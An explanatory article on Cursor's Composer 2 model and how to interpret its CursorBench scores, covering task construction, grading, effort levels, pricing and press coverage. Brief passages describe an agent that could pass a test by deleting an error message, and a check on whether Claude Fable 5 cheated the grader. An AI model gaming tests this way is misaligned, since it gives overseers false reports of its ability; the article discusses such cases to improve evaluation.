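# Composer 2's scores on CursorBench and public coding benchmarks, and how to judge them

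## Composer 2 and how a coding agent is scored

Composer 2 is an AI model for writing and changing software. The American company Cursor released it on 19 March 2026 and reported a score of 61.3 on CursorBench, a collection of programming tasks, which means it solved roughly 61 per cent of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 63.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (59.1) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) scored slightly lower. All four figures come from the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor wrote the tasks, keeps them private, and ran both its own and its competitors' models on them.

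### Cursor and its owner

Cursor's product is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The developer types a request and picks a model, and the agent works on the files. Many of the models belong to other companies. When Composer 2 launched, VentureBeat reported that individual plans ranged from free to $200 a month, and that the more expensive ones included more use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Composer is Cursor's own line of models, and Composer 2 was available only inside Cursor's product.

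OpenAI and Anthropic supply Cursor with models and also sell competing coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to the same customers. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* points out that Cursor's prices and margins depend on these suppliers as long as it buys from them. Cursor could escape this dependence with an in-house model that scores close to theirs and costs less. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, calls the company "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own. That claim is less persuasive because Cursor's own model is also in the ranking.

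SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models. At the end of November, it renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, a name it also uses for its coding tool for the terminal (the text window where developers type commands). AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that both products now run on Cursor's agent software.

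Cursor still sells rivals' models, though it nearly lost OpenAI's. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the editor on 12 November. It didn't cut access on that date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). So the business that runs CursorBench now has two model families of its own, Composer and Grok, and sells them alongside its competitors' models.

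### What Composer 2 is

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so it uses only a fraction of them (32 billion) to process any given piece of text. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code, ending this stage with a short round of training on targeted coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted a coding problem several times and the training system rated the attempts and adjusted the parameters to favour the better ones. These attempts took place in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools and surrounding software that paying users get, which may also help the model on a test that Cursor runs in that software.

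Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. The base model became public when a developer who posts as Fynn routed the editor's network traffic through a proxy server and found "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the name of the model it was calling. VentureBeat reported that within hours Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson confirmed the finding, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving Kimi out had been a mistake. Robinson also said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, a figure that eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) repeats. The disclosure gives readers a baseline, because Kimi K2.5 without Cursor's training scored 36.0 on CursorBench. The gap between that and Composer 2's 61.3 is a rough measure of what Cursor's training added on this test.

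Cursor sold Composer 2 partly on price. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *Introducing Composer 2* announced two versions that Cursor describes as equally intelligent, and Cursor made the faster, more expensive one the default. The rates for the older Composer and the two best-known competitors come from VentureBeat and The Decoder in March 2026.

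| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2 Fast (default) | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $17.50 |
| GPT-5.4 (short inputs) | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task, because it may use several times as many tokens as another model to do the same job. Cursor therefore also published each model's median cost per CursorBench task. Composer 2 cost about as much per task as smaller models, or as larger models on their low settings.

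### One run, from task to score

A language model on its own only produces text. To change a codebase, it needs a harness, which is software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results. The harness consists of the prompts, the tools, the rules for what to keep in context during long tasks, and any time limits. The model and harness together form a coding agent, and a benchmark always measures the combination.

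Anthropic's customer story describes a task in which someone pasted in a stack trace (the list of function calls under way when a program crashed) and added one word, "fix".

At the start of a run, Cursor loads a copy of the codebase, in the state the agent will start from, into an isolated virtual machine. This lets the agent run anything without causing damage and gives every attempt the same starting point. The machines are part of Anyrun, an internal platform that Cursor also uses for training and for the cloud agents it sells.

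Next, the harness puts together the prompt. For Composer 2, the prompt contains a system message with standing instructions, a specification of how to call each tool, information about recently used files, any earlier messages from the user, and finally the task.

Then the agent works in a loop. The model writes an action containing one or more tool calls, and the harness executes them and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next action. Composer 2's tools let it read and edit files, run shell commands, search the codebase and search the web. To fix the crash, it might open the file named in the last line of the trace, look for other code that calls the faulty function, make an edit, run the program, see it fail differently, and edit again. On Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0, a later and harder version of the test, the average number of steps per task ranges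 from 18 to 324, depending on the model.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts the loop into notation. If x is the prompt, a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tool outputs, then the model draws its i-th action at random from a probability distribution

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁),

that is, from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything that has happened so far. The randomness matters for scoring. Two attempts at the same task can part ways at the first action and end with one success and one failure, even though model, harness and codebase are identical.

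Composer 2 can take in at most about 200,000 tokens of this history at once. As it gets near the limit, it writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary. Reinforcement learning also trained this skill by giving summaries that led to a good result the same reward as the rest of the attempt.

When the agent stops, it leaves the final state of the files and perhaps a written answer. A grader then determines whether the task is solved. The grader can be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether the code does what it should), a written rubric, or another language model that reads the result. Unit tests take little compute and give consistent results, but a test written for one particular solution will fail a different one that works just as well. A rubric or a model can allow for different solutions, but every verdict then involves some judgement.

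Because of the randomness, Cursor goes through the whole set of tasks several times and pools the verdicts:

score = 100 × attempts judged solved ÷ (number of tasks × number of passes).

The score of 61.3 is the average success rate of single attempts, which can differ from the share of tasks the agent can solve. An agent that always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40 scores 60, and so does an agent with a 60 per cent chance on each of the 100. If both get three tries per task and a task counts as solved when any try works, the first still scores 60, while the second scores about 94. Cursor's researchers also tracked this more generous count, called best-of-K, and found that both it and the average rose during reinforcement learning.

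### Points, per cent and effort

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and its operator runs each agent through them three times, for 150 attempts per agent. Agent A solves 19, 21 and 20 tasks, for 60 successes and a score of 40. Agent B solves 25, 24 and 26, for 75 successes and a score of 50. B's score is 10 points higher than A's, or 25 per cent higher, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Both figures are correct, and headlines tend to use the larger one.

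Cursor's report on Composer 2 uses the percent sign for both relative improvements and differences in points. It gives a 37% relative improvement over Composer 1.5 on CursorBench. The printed scores, 61.3 and 44.2, are 17.1 points apart, which is a relative improvement of about 39%. The report also gives a 7.8% improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing in several programming languages. The scores there are 73.7 and 65.9, so 7.8 is the difference in points, and the relative improvement is about 12%. Comparing the 37% directly with the 7.8% makes the two results look further apart than they are.

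To know what was tested, a reader also needs the model's effort level, a setting in most current models that controls how much they reason before and during the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the CursorBench results, lists each level separately because more effort raises the score but takes more money and time. On CursorBench 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.7 at its lowest level, for $1.17 a task, and 57.8 at its highest, for $13.43. That 14-point gap is several times the distance between Composer 2 and its nearest competitors in the March table, where Cursor marked the Opus 4.6 result as "High" and gave no level for GPT-5.4.

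The harness can change a score by a similar amount. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, reported a score of 73.0 for the model on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor got 65.1 when it ran the model on the same benchmark in its own harness. Some of the difference may be due to the prompt, since Cursor gave the agent little more than the bug report and a request to solve it, with no instructions about writing or running tests.

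## What CursorBench asks an agent to do and how answers are graded

Cursor quoted CursorBench scores months before it explained the test. When it launched the first Composer model in October 2025, readers on the forum Hacker News asked what the benchmark measured and how. Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher who posts there as srush, replied that Cursor's engineers had recorded real questions they put to models, along with the resulting code changes, and that the team had then cleaned these up.

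On 11 March 2026, eight days before releasing Composer 2, Cursor published a longer explanation in a blog post titled "How we compare model quality in Cursor". The post's summary describes a "hybrid online-offline eval process". CursorBench is the offline part, in which models work through a fixed set of tasks. In the online part, Cursor observes what happens when real users work with a model.

### From an engineer's session to a task

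The tasks start from a tool called Cursor Blame. Most software teams keep the history of their code in Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a "commit". Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line of a file and in which commit. Cursor introduced Cursor Blame with version 2.4 of its editor to add whether each line came from autocomplete, an agent or a person. For lines an agent wrote, Cursor also records the model and links to a summary of the conversation that produced them.

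This link lets Cursor trace finished code back to the request behind it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an essay about the March post. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make failed uploads retry, corrects the result by hand and commits it. Cursor Blame links the committed lines to the request the engineer typed. That request can serve as the task's prompt, the code before the change as the starting point, and the committed change as a reference answer, which programmers often call a gold patch.

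Cursor has not published its rules for cleaning the sessions, though some of the work is easy to guess. A message from the middle of a conversation ("no, the other one") makes no sense without the earlier messages, and a commit often includes changes unrelated to the request. Cursor has to repair or drop such cases, so the tasks are edited versions of real sessions.

Working back from finished code also leaves out sessions where no model managed the request and the engineer gave up, because there is no commit to trace. Rush's older method, which also needed a finished change, has the same gap. The tasks therefore probably lean towards requests that somebody completed, with or without much help from an agent.

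Cursor is less clear about whose sessions these are. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the tasks to Cursor's own engineering team but also mentions large codebases "including our own", so some of the code may belong to others. Cursor's leaderboard refers only to "real Cursor sessions", which could mean customers' sessions. Most of the material is probably Cursor's own, since Rush gave the company's internal code as the reason for not releasing the benchmark. Both tasks that Cursor has published in detail concern software that runs language models, as one would expect from an AI company. A team that writes accounting software or appliance firmware can't tell how much of the benchmark resembles its work.

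Cursor replaces the tasks every two to three months, according to the same essay. CursorBench-3, the version behind the March scores, involves changing more than twice as many lines and files as the first version. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) attributes this growth to engineers handing bigger jobs to agents, not to a decision by Cursor to make the benchmark harder. That is partly right, but Cursor also writes that it updates the tasks to keep the best models from all scoring near the top. A team with that aim will pick harder tasks even if its colleagues' habits stay the same.

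### Four complaints about public benchmarks

Cursor gives four reasons for building its own test, all of them faults it finds in the public ones.

Cursor's first complaint about public benchmarks is that their tasks are unrepresentative. SWE-bench, a family of tests made from problem reports on open-source projects, consists mostly of isolated bug fixes. Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, but many of its tasks are puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that have little to do with ordinary software engineering. Taking tasks from engineers' daily work is a sensible remedy, but in March CursorBench covered a narrower range of that work than later descriptions suggest. Epoch AI lists codebase understanding, planning and code review among the skills it covers, but Cursor's changelog shows that these were added only in version 3.1. The tasks behind Composer 2's score of 61.3 focused on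 editing, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and fixing bugs.

Public benchmarks also often over-specify their prompts, because unit tests can fail a good solution that differs from the expected one. The agent then doesn't have to work out what the developer wants, which is a large part of the job. CursorBench keeps its prompts short and vague, so its grader has to handle varied answers.

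Cursor argues that public benchmark tasks come from open repositories and end up in training data, so a model may remember a solution instead of finding it. CursorBench uses private code. Cursor also argues that fixed, narrow tests produce scores that are too close together. For example, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 73.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scores 74.9. Their scores are further apart on Terminal-Bench, which has a wider mix of tasks.

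Finally, Cursor objects that public benchmarks measure little besides correctness, while developers also care about readable code, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session. CursorBench only partly addresses this. Cursor publishes costs and token counts next to the scores, and Heloir Yan rightly praises the chart in the March post that plots correctness against the number of tokens a model writes. But the headline number is a correctness score, as Epoch AI describes it, and Cursor calls it "accuracy" in its technical report. An agent that solves a task slowly, with ugly code, may therefore score the same as one that solves it quickly and well.

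### Short prompts and long changes

Cursor supports the complaint about prompts with measurements. The median CursorBench prompt is 390 characters long, while the medians for the public benchmarks range from 1,185 to 3,055. CursorBench tasks also require larger code changes. The median reference answer changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) reported a larger figure, an average of 352 lines of code across eight files per CursorBench challenge. The two figures are compatible if 352 is the mean and 181 is the median. For example, five tasks that change 40, 90, 181, 349 and 1,100 lines have a median of 181 and a mean of 352, because the largest task raises the mean but not the median. Code changes usually have this lopsided distribution. The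 SWE-bench figures of 7 to 10 lines are also medians, so they should be compared with 181. Comparing 352 with 7 would make CursorBench's changes look 50 times as large, when the ratio of medians is between 18 and 26.

More lines do not always mean a harder task. Renaming a function across a large codebase can change hundreds of lines and require almost no thought, while a one-line fix can take a day to find. Still, many tasks in the public tests require very small changes. Heloir Yan counts 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need only one or two lines. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its prompts are also short, a third the length of those in SWE-bench Pro (a harder relative of SWE-bench), but it raises the difficulty through stricter quality standards, not size alone.

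Prompt length also understates how much information the agent gets, because it includes only what the engineer typed, and engineers often attached something. The prompt in Cursor's first published example has about 250 characters, but it points to specific lines of a file and to a folder of logs, so the agent has plenty of information, most of it irrelevant.

### A retry loop that fails after succeeding

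In that example, a program runs a scoring step and retries it up to three times if it fails. The engineer reports that attempts 2 and 3 succeeded, yet the program ended with an error message about failing after three attempts. The engineer asks the agent to check 35 specific lines of code for a bug, read the logs, and fix the problem.

Nothing in those 35 lines is wrong. They contain a fairly new JavaScript keyword, `using`, which makes a program clean up after itself automatically when it leaves a block of code. Older JavaScript engines don't know the keyword, so a build tool called esbuild translates it into older constructions before the program runs. The translated code needs a variable to remember whether an error occurred inside the block. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild gave that variable to the whole function instead of to a single pass through the loop, and nothing reset it between passes.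 The failure then unfolds like this:

1. Attempt 1 fails, and the variable stores the error.
2. Attempt 2 succeeds. As the program leaves the block, the translated code checks the variable, finds the old error and raises it again. The loop treats this as a new failure and starts attempt 3.
3. Attempt 3 also succeeds and also ends with the old error. The program has now used up its attempts and reports failure.

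An agent that reads only the source file can't see the fault, because it exists only in the code that esbuild generates. The logs contain warnings from unrelated services that look like possible causes. But they also show a sequence of events that could not have happened if the program had run exactly as written, and an agent that notices this has a reason to suspect the build.

Several repairs would work, so an answer can't be graded just by comparing it with the engineer's own patch. The agent could switch to a version of esbuild without the bug, replace `using` with explicit clean-up code, or move the body of the loop into its own function so that every attempt gets a fresh variable. These changes touch different files, but all of them would pass a test that builds the program, forces attempt 1 to fail and attempt 2 to succeed, and checks that the program reports success. An agent could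 also pass that test by deleting the final error message, so a second test would have to make all three attempts fail and expect an error. Cursor has published the cause of the bug but not what an agent must do to pass, so it is unclear whether a working repair is enough or the agent must also explain the cause.

### A streaming fault in 954 files

In the second example, the engineer asks how common a bug is, and the evidence is a folder of 954 response files. Chat programs display a model's answer while the model is still writing it, by adding each new fragment to the text already on the screen. In some of Cursor's saved responses this went wrong, and the text repeated the same opening many times, a little longer on each line. The engineer pastes in six lines as a sample and guesses that the fault occurs mostly in the part where the model reasons before answering.

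The agent has to write a detector because 954 files are too many to read comfortably, and it must adjust the detector until it flags the faulty responses but not the healthy ones. This is difficult because ordinary text, such as a list, can also have lines that begin with the same words. The engineer also doesn't mention a variant of the fault in which the text grows for only two lines and then settles into a line that repeats more and more times. A detector built around the six sample lines can miss this variant, and the agent will learn of it only by looking through actual responses.

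Cursor published the core of its reference solution. The code reads the first line of each block of reasoning. That line must have between 2 and 50 characters. The code then cuts the block into pieces at every later line that starts with those same characters. If the block opens with at least three consecutive pieces, each repeating the whole previous piece and adding to it, the code counts the response as faulty.

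A program can grade this task by comparing the agent's count with the expected one, but the expected count depends on a good deal of judgement about what makes a response faulty. The engineer wrote that the fault occurs *mostly* in the reasoning, while the published code searches *only* there. If a few of the 954 responses have the fault outside the reasoning, an agent that finds them will be marked wrong despite doing more careful work, though there may be no such cases. An agent can also get the right total by accident, if its detector misses one faulty response and flags one healthy one. Asking for a list of the affected files would expose those errors.

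### How the grader decides

Heloir Yan argues that long prompts with short solutions test how well a model follows instructions, while short prompts with long solutions test how well it infers what the user meant. The two published tasks fit this only loosely. In both, what the engineer wants is clear (fix the error, count the faults), and the difficulty is in the investigation. Another task, which Cursor's evaluation engineer Nate Schmidt described in Anthropic's customer story, comes closer. In its prompt, the user blames the wrong module for a problem, and the task tests whether the model challenges the user or accepts the mistake and gets stuck.

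Requests that don't specify exactly what the developer wants are the hardest to grade. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up" the code that handles logins, one agent may split a long function into five, another may delete unused options, and a third may do both and rename half the variables. Two reviewers on the same team might disagree about which changes to accept. Unit tests can show that logging in still works, but not that the code is cleaner. Cognition gives the agent the project's testing and style guidelines along with the task, which narrows the range of acceptable answers. Cursor's harness can supply such rules too, but Cursor hasn't said how many CursorBench tasks include them.

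Only some details of Cursor's grader are known. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* describes it as an "agentic grader" that allows several correct answers. The term suggests a language model that can use tools to open and run the changed files before grading them. The same essay says the evaluation checks whether new code follows the codebase's existing structure, and TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* lists code quality, efficiency and behaviour alongside correctness. Neither makes clear whether a correct but clumsy solution passes. Schmidt told Anthropic that his team assumes the answer will be correct and scores whether the model understood the request. Cursor's changelog for version 3.1 mentions improved grading criteria for some edit tasks. So the criteria differ between tasks, and Cursor later kept some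 of those it used in March and improved others.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let p be the share of attempts in which an agent truly solves the task, r the share of good solutions that the grader wrongly rejects, and f the share of bad solutions that it wrongly accepts. Then

measured score = 100 × [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f].

With p = 0.60 and both error rates at 5 per cent, the agent scores 59 instead of 60. If the grader has the same error rates for every agent, the ranking stays the same and the gaps shrink slightly, so a true difference of 5 points becomes 4.5. Unequal error rates can distort the comparison more. Suppose two agents each solve 60 per cent of the tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the first agent's good solutions and 8 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the first agent's code tends to look more like the reference. If f, the share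 of bad solutions wrongly accepted, is still 5 per cent for both, they score 60.8 and 57.2. That 3.6-point gap is larger than the 3.1 points between Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These error rates are invented for the example, and the real ones may be much smaller, but Cursor has not published any.

The usual way to estimate grading errors is to have experienced programmers grade a sample of the same attempts and count the disagreements. Cursor has described a less systematic check. When Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored suspiciously well, Schmidt's team read through its work on the hardest tasks to see if it had cheated, and concluded that it had not. Such reading can catch an agent that got a wrong solution past the grader, but it is less likely to catch good solutions marked as failures unless somebody reads the failures just as carefully.

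Cursor also runs five smaller evaluations next to CursorBench, each with written rubrics:

- Intent: how the model handles ambiguous prompts.
- Instruction following: how well it obeys system prompts, users' requests, and the rules and skills that a project defines.
- Eager editing: whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.
- Code quality: how good its code and comments are.
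- Interruption: how it copes when a user breaks in or gives feedback halfway through.

To make one of these evaluations, the researchers choose a kind of behaviour that matters, pick situations that provoke it and write criteria for judging the result. The evaluations partly answer the complaint that benchmarks measure only correctness. But the technical report gives scores only for CursorBench and two public benchmarks, not for any of the five evaluations. A buyer can't tell from Composer 2's CursorBench score of 61.3 whether it rewrites files when asked a simple question.

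### What Cursor has not published

In October 2025, Hacker News users asked Rush how many questions the benchmark contained, how they were spread across domains, and which programming languages they involved. Rush's comment page shows no reply to these questions. Cursor has since released several new versions of CursorBench and posted results for version 4.1 in November 2026, so it has had many chances to publish these details.

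| Detail | What Cursor disclosed about the March test | What it has added since |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mix of tasks | Editing, refactoring and bug fixing, without proportions; no list of languages | New task types in later versions, again without proportions |
| The tasks themselves | Two examples, one of them shortened and disguised | Outlines of two more, through Anthropic |
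| Grader | Several correct answers allowed | A changelog entry about better criteria for some edit tasks |
| Passes through the task set | "Multiple" | Nothing |
| Results for each task | Only the overall score and typical costs per model | Average cost, tokens and steps for each model and effort level, but still no results by task |

Rush said the benchmark is private because it uses Cursor's internal code. That is a good reason to withhold the tasks, and publishing them would also let them leak into other companies' training data. But Cursor could still publish the number of tasks and a table listing each task by number, with its category and each model's success rate, without revealing any code. The table would let outsiders see whether Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6 comes from the whole test or a handful of tasks, and whether it holds for the kind of work they do.

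## Reading the CursorBench result

Cursor hasn't published CursorBench results for individual tasks, so readers have to start from one overall score per model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists ten such scores for CursorBench-3. "High" after a model's name is its effort level, which is shown where the report states one.

| Model | Maker | CursorBench-3 score | Difference from Composer 2, in points |
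|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 63.9 | +2.6 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 61.3 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 59.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | Anthropic | 58.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 56.5 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 High | Anthropic | 48.4 | −12.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor | 44.2 | −17.1 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 42.7 | −18.6 |
| Composer 1 | Cursor | 38.0 | −23.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 36.0 | −25.3 |

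Five models score between 56.5 and 63.9, and the next, Opus 4.5, is 8.1 points below the lowest of them. Composer 2 is clearly in this upper group, unlike Composer 1.5. Composer 2's rank within the group is less certain, because the nearest scores are only 2 or 3 points away and gaps that small may be partly due to chance.

Some other CursorBench figures in circulation are estimates based on the positions of dots on Cursor's charts. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* overestimates Composer 1.5's score by almost 4 points this way, which would shrink Composer 2's improvement from 17 points to about 13.

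### How the press ranked it

VentureBeat reported that Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 but trailed GPT-5.4. The table shows the same order, but the article's scores for the rival models come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work. GPT-5.4's lead over Composer 2 is about five times as large on that test as on CursorBench. A reader who took the scores for CursorBench results would therefore overestimate GPT-5.4's lead on Cursor's own test.

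Cursor's launch announcement gave CursorBench numbers only for its own three models and showed the competitors on a chart, so journalists had little else to print that day. The technical report's full table probably came out after the first news stories, because the report cites a web page accessed on 24 March.

Other coverage was less precise. Constellation Research wrote that Composer 2 "outperforms models from OpenAI and Anthropic". That is true of GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Opus, but not of GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model in the table. Techzine used "state-of-the-art coding" in its headline, which normally means the best result anyone has achieved, but Composer 2 came second on Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor used the phrase "frontier-level", which only requires being close to the best.

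### Three ways to state the gain

Composer 1.5 came out in February 2026, about a month before Composer 2. The improvement from one to the other can be stated as

- 17.1 points (61.3 − 44.2);
- 38.7 per cent more tasks solved (17.1 ÷ 44.2);
- 31 per cent fewer tasks failed (17.1 ÷ 55.8, since Composer 1.5 failed 55.8 tasks in every 100).

The gain in points is the easiest figure to plan with. A team that hands over 100 tasks like these can expect the agent to solve about 17 more of them. The percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score. A gain of 17.1 points would be an improvement of 86 per cent for a model that started at 20, and of 21 per cent for one that started at 80. The reduction in failures is useful to someone who has to fix the agent's failures. They would have about a third fewer to fix, but almost 39 tasks in 100 would still fail.

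When the older score is below 50, the percentage gain in solved tasks is larger than the percentage fall in failures. When it is above 50, the fall in failures is larger. For example, Composer 2 solves 5 per cent more tasks than Opus 4.6 and fails 7 per cent fewer. A company that picks the more impressive figure each time will therefore switch from counting successes to counting failures as its models improve.

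The 37 per cent gain that Cursor reports over Composer 1.5 would fit a Composer 1.5 score of about 44.7, so it may come from a different run of that model. The discrepancy is too small to matter for any decision. The 61 per cent gain that Cursor reports over Composer 1 agrees with the table.

The 17.1-point gain is also a net figure. In every 100 tasks, Composer 2 might solve all those that Composer 1.5 solved plus 17 more, or it might solve 25 new ones and fail 8 that Composer 1.5 solved. A team that relies on Composer 1.5 for a particular kind of job should test Composer 2 on that job before switching.

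### What the gain over the base model measures

Composer 2 scores 25.3 points higher on CursorBench than its base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor ran both models on the same tasks in its own harness and takes the difference as evidence that its training works. The difference is good evidence that the training made the model much better at working inside Cursor, which is what Cursor's customers pay for.

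The 25.3-point gap between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 is weaker evidence about programming skill, because Kimi K2.5 had not trained in the harness it was tested in. During training, a model learns which tools exist, how to call them, what their output looks like and when to stop. In an unfamiliar harness, it may format an edit incorrectly or search a codebase clumsily, and fail a task whose solution it could have written. Composer 2 had practised with Cursor's tools throughout its reinforcement learning. The gap therefore reflects both better programming and greater familiarity with the tools, and Cursor has published nothing that separates the two.

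On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than Moonshot reported, which gives a rough idea of the size of the handicap. If the handicap on CursorBench were the same, Kimi K2.5 would score about 44 in a harness that suited it, and Cursor's training would account for about 17 points. But the handicap could easily be much smaller or larger. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* describes a comparison of three products, all running Opus 4.5, in which the number of tasks solved differed by at most 17 out of 731, or 2.3 points. It also describes a test by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor in which Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in one harness and 78 per cent in another.

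Composer 2 also works longer on each task than Kimi K2.5. On Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 3.1, a later version with more kinds of tasks, Composer 2 averages 40 steps and 14,163 tokens per task, while Kimi K2.5 averages 30 steps and 9,446 tokens (Cursor, 2026). So Cursor's training may have made the model more persistent, among other things. An agent that stops after its first plausible edit will fail tasks that it could have solved by running the program and trying again.

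Cursor's choice of base model is another reason not to read too much into the starting score of 36.0. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over GLM-5, another open model, even though GLM-5 scored 6.7 points higher on CursorBench. It ignored coding-agent benchmarks at this stage because reinforcement learning changes agent skills so much that early scores predict little. Instead, it compared the models' knowledge of programming libraries, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 came first on the knowledge test, with 83.2 per cent against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek was best on the other two, but Cursor also gave weight to how efficiently Kimi ran on its systems. If Cursor is right about early scores, Kimi K2.5 had much more ability than its score of 36.0 reflected, and some of the 25.3-point gain came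 from making that ability usable.

The gain also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible for it. In its announcement, Cursor says continued pretraining provided a far stronger base for reinforcement learning. The technical report supports this with an experiment on a much smaller Qwen model. The researchers gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. This is a sensible test of the idea, but it doesn't show how Composer 2 would have scored without the extra pretraining.

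### Which effort level each rival used

Composer 2 is second in the table, and SiliconANGLE reported that it came third; both are correct. The table has one row for GPT-5.4, while Cursor's chart shows that model at several effort levels. Composer 2 scored below GPT-5.4's high and medium effort levels and above its low one.

The table gives no effort level for the OpenAI models. However, *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* reports that an earlier Cursor chart labels GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 as high effort, with exactly the same scores as the table. So 63.9 is almost certainly GPT-5.4's score at high effort. Cursor hasn't published scores for medium and low, but the order puts limits on them. Medium must be above 61.3 and is presumably no higher than 63.9, so dropping from high to medium lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 2.6 points. Low must be below 61.3.

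Cursor's CursorBench 3.1 results for GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, show how much each step up in effort adds to the score and cost.

| GPT-5.5 effort level | Score | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.8 | 4,923 | 24 | $1.19 |
| Medium | 59.2 | 9,065 | 35 | $2.22 |
| High | 62.6 | 13,329 | 40 | $3.59 |
| Extra high | 64.3 | 17,905 | 46 | $4.37 |

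Raising effort from low to medium adds 10.4 points for about a dollar, while going from medium to high costs more and adds only 3.4. The size of the effect also varies a lot between models, so there is no standard correction for effort. On Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen gains 37.5 points from its lowest effort level to its highest, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 gains only 7.9.

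Cursor lists Composer 2 at a single setting. How long it works on a task depends on habits it acquired in training, where Cursor subtracted a penalty for long attempts from the reward:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)].

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of work adds a penalty of roughly (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as the attempt gets longer. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for an extra unit is 1 at the start and 0.1 once x reaches 99. This teaches the model to finish easy tasks quickly without giving up early on hard ones.

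Which model ranks first on CursorBench can depend on the settings chosen for its rivals. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it published two scores for GPT-5.5, 59.2 at the default setting of medium and 64.3 at extra high. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2, which is above the first and below the second. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* therefore reports that Composer 2.5 led CursorBench when every model ran at its default setting in Cursor.

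Scores at default effort are most relevant to someone who never changes the settings, and scores at the highest effort are most relevant to someone with a very hard problem. Cursor's March table listed its main rivals' scores at high effort. That was fair to them in a ranking by score alone, but GPT-5.4 also has an extra-high level, so its score of 63.9 may not be the best it can do.

### Score against cost

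Rival models score higher at high effort but also cost more, so Cursor's cost chart shows GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at high, medium and low effort. It plots each model's CursorBench score against its median cost per task. Cursor calls Composer 2's position on the chart "Pareto-optimal".

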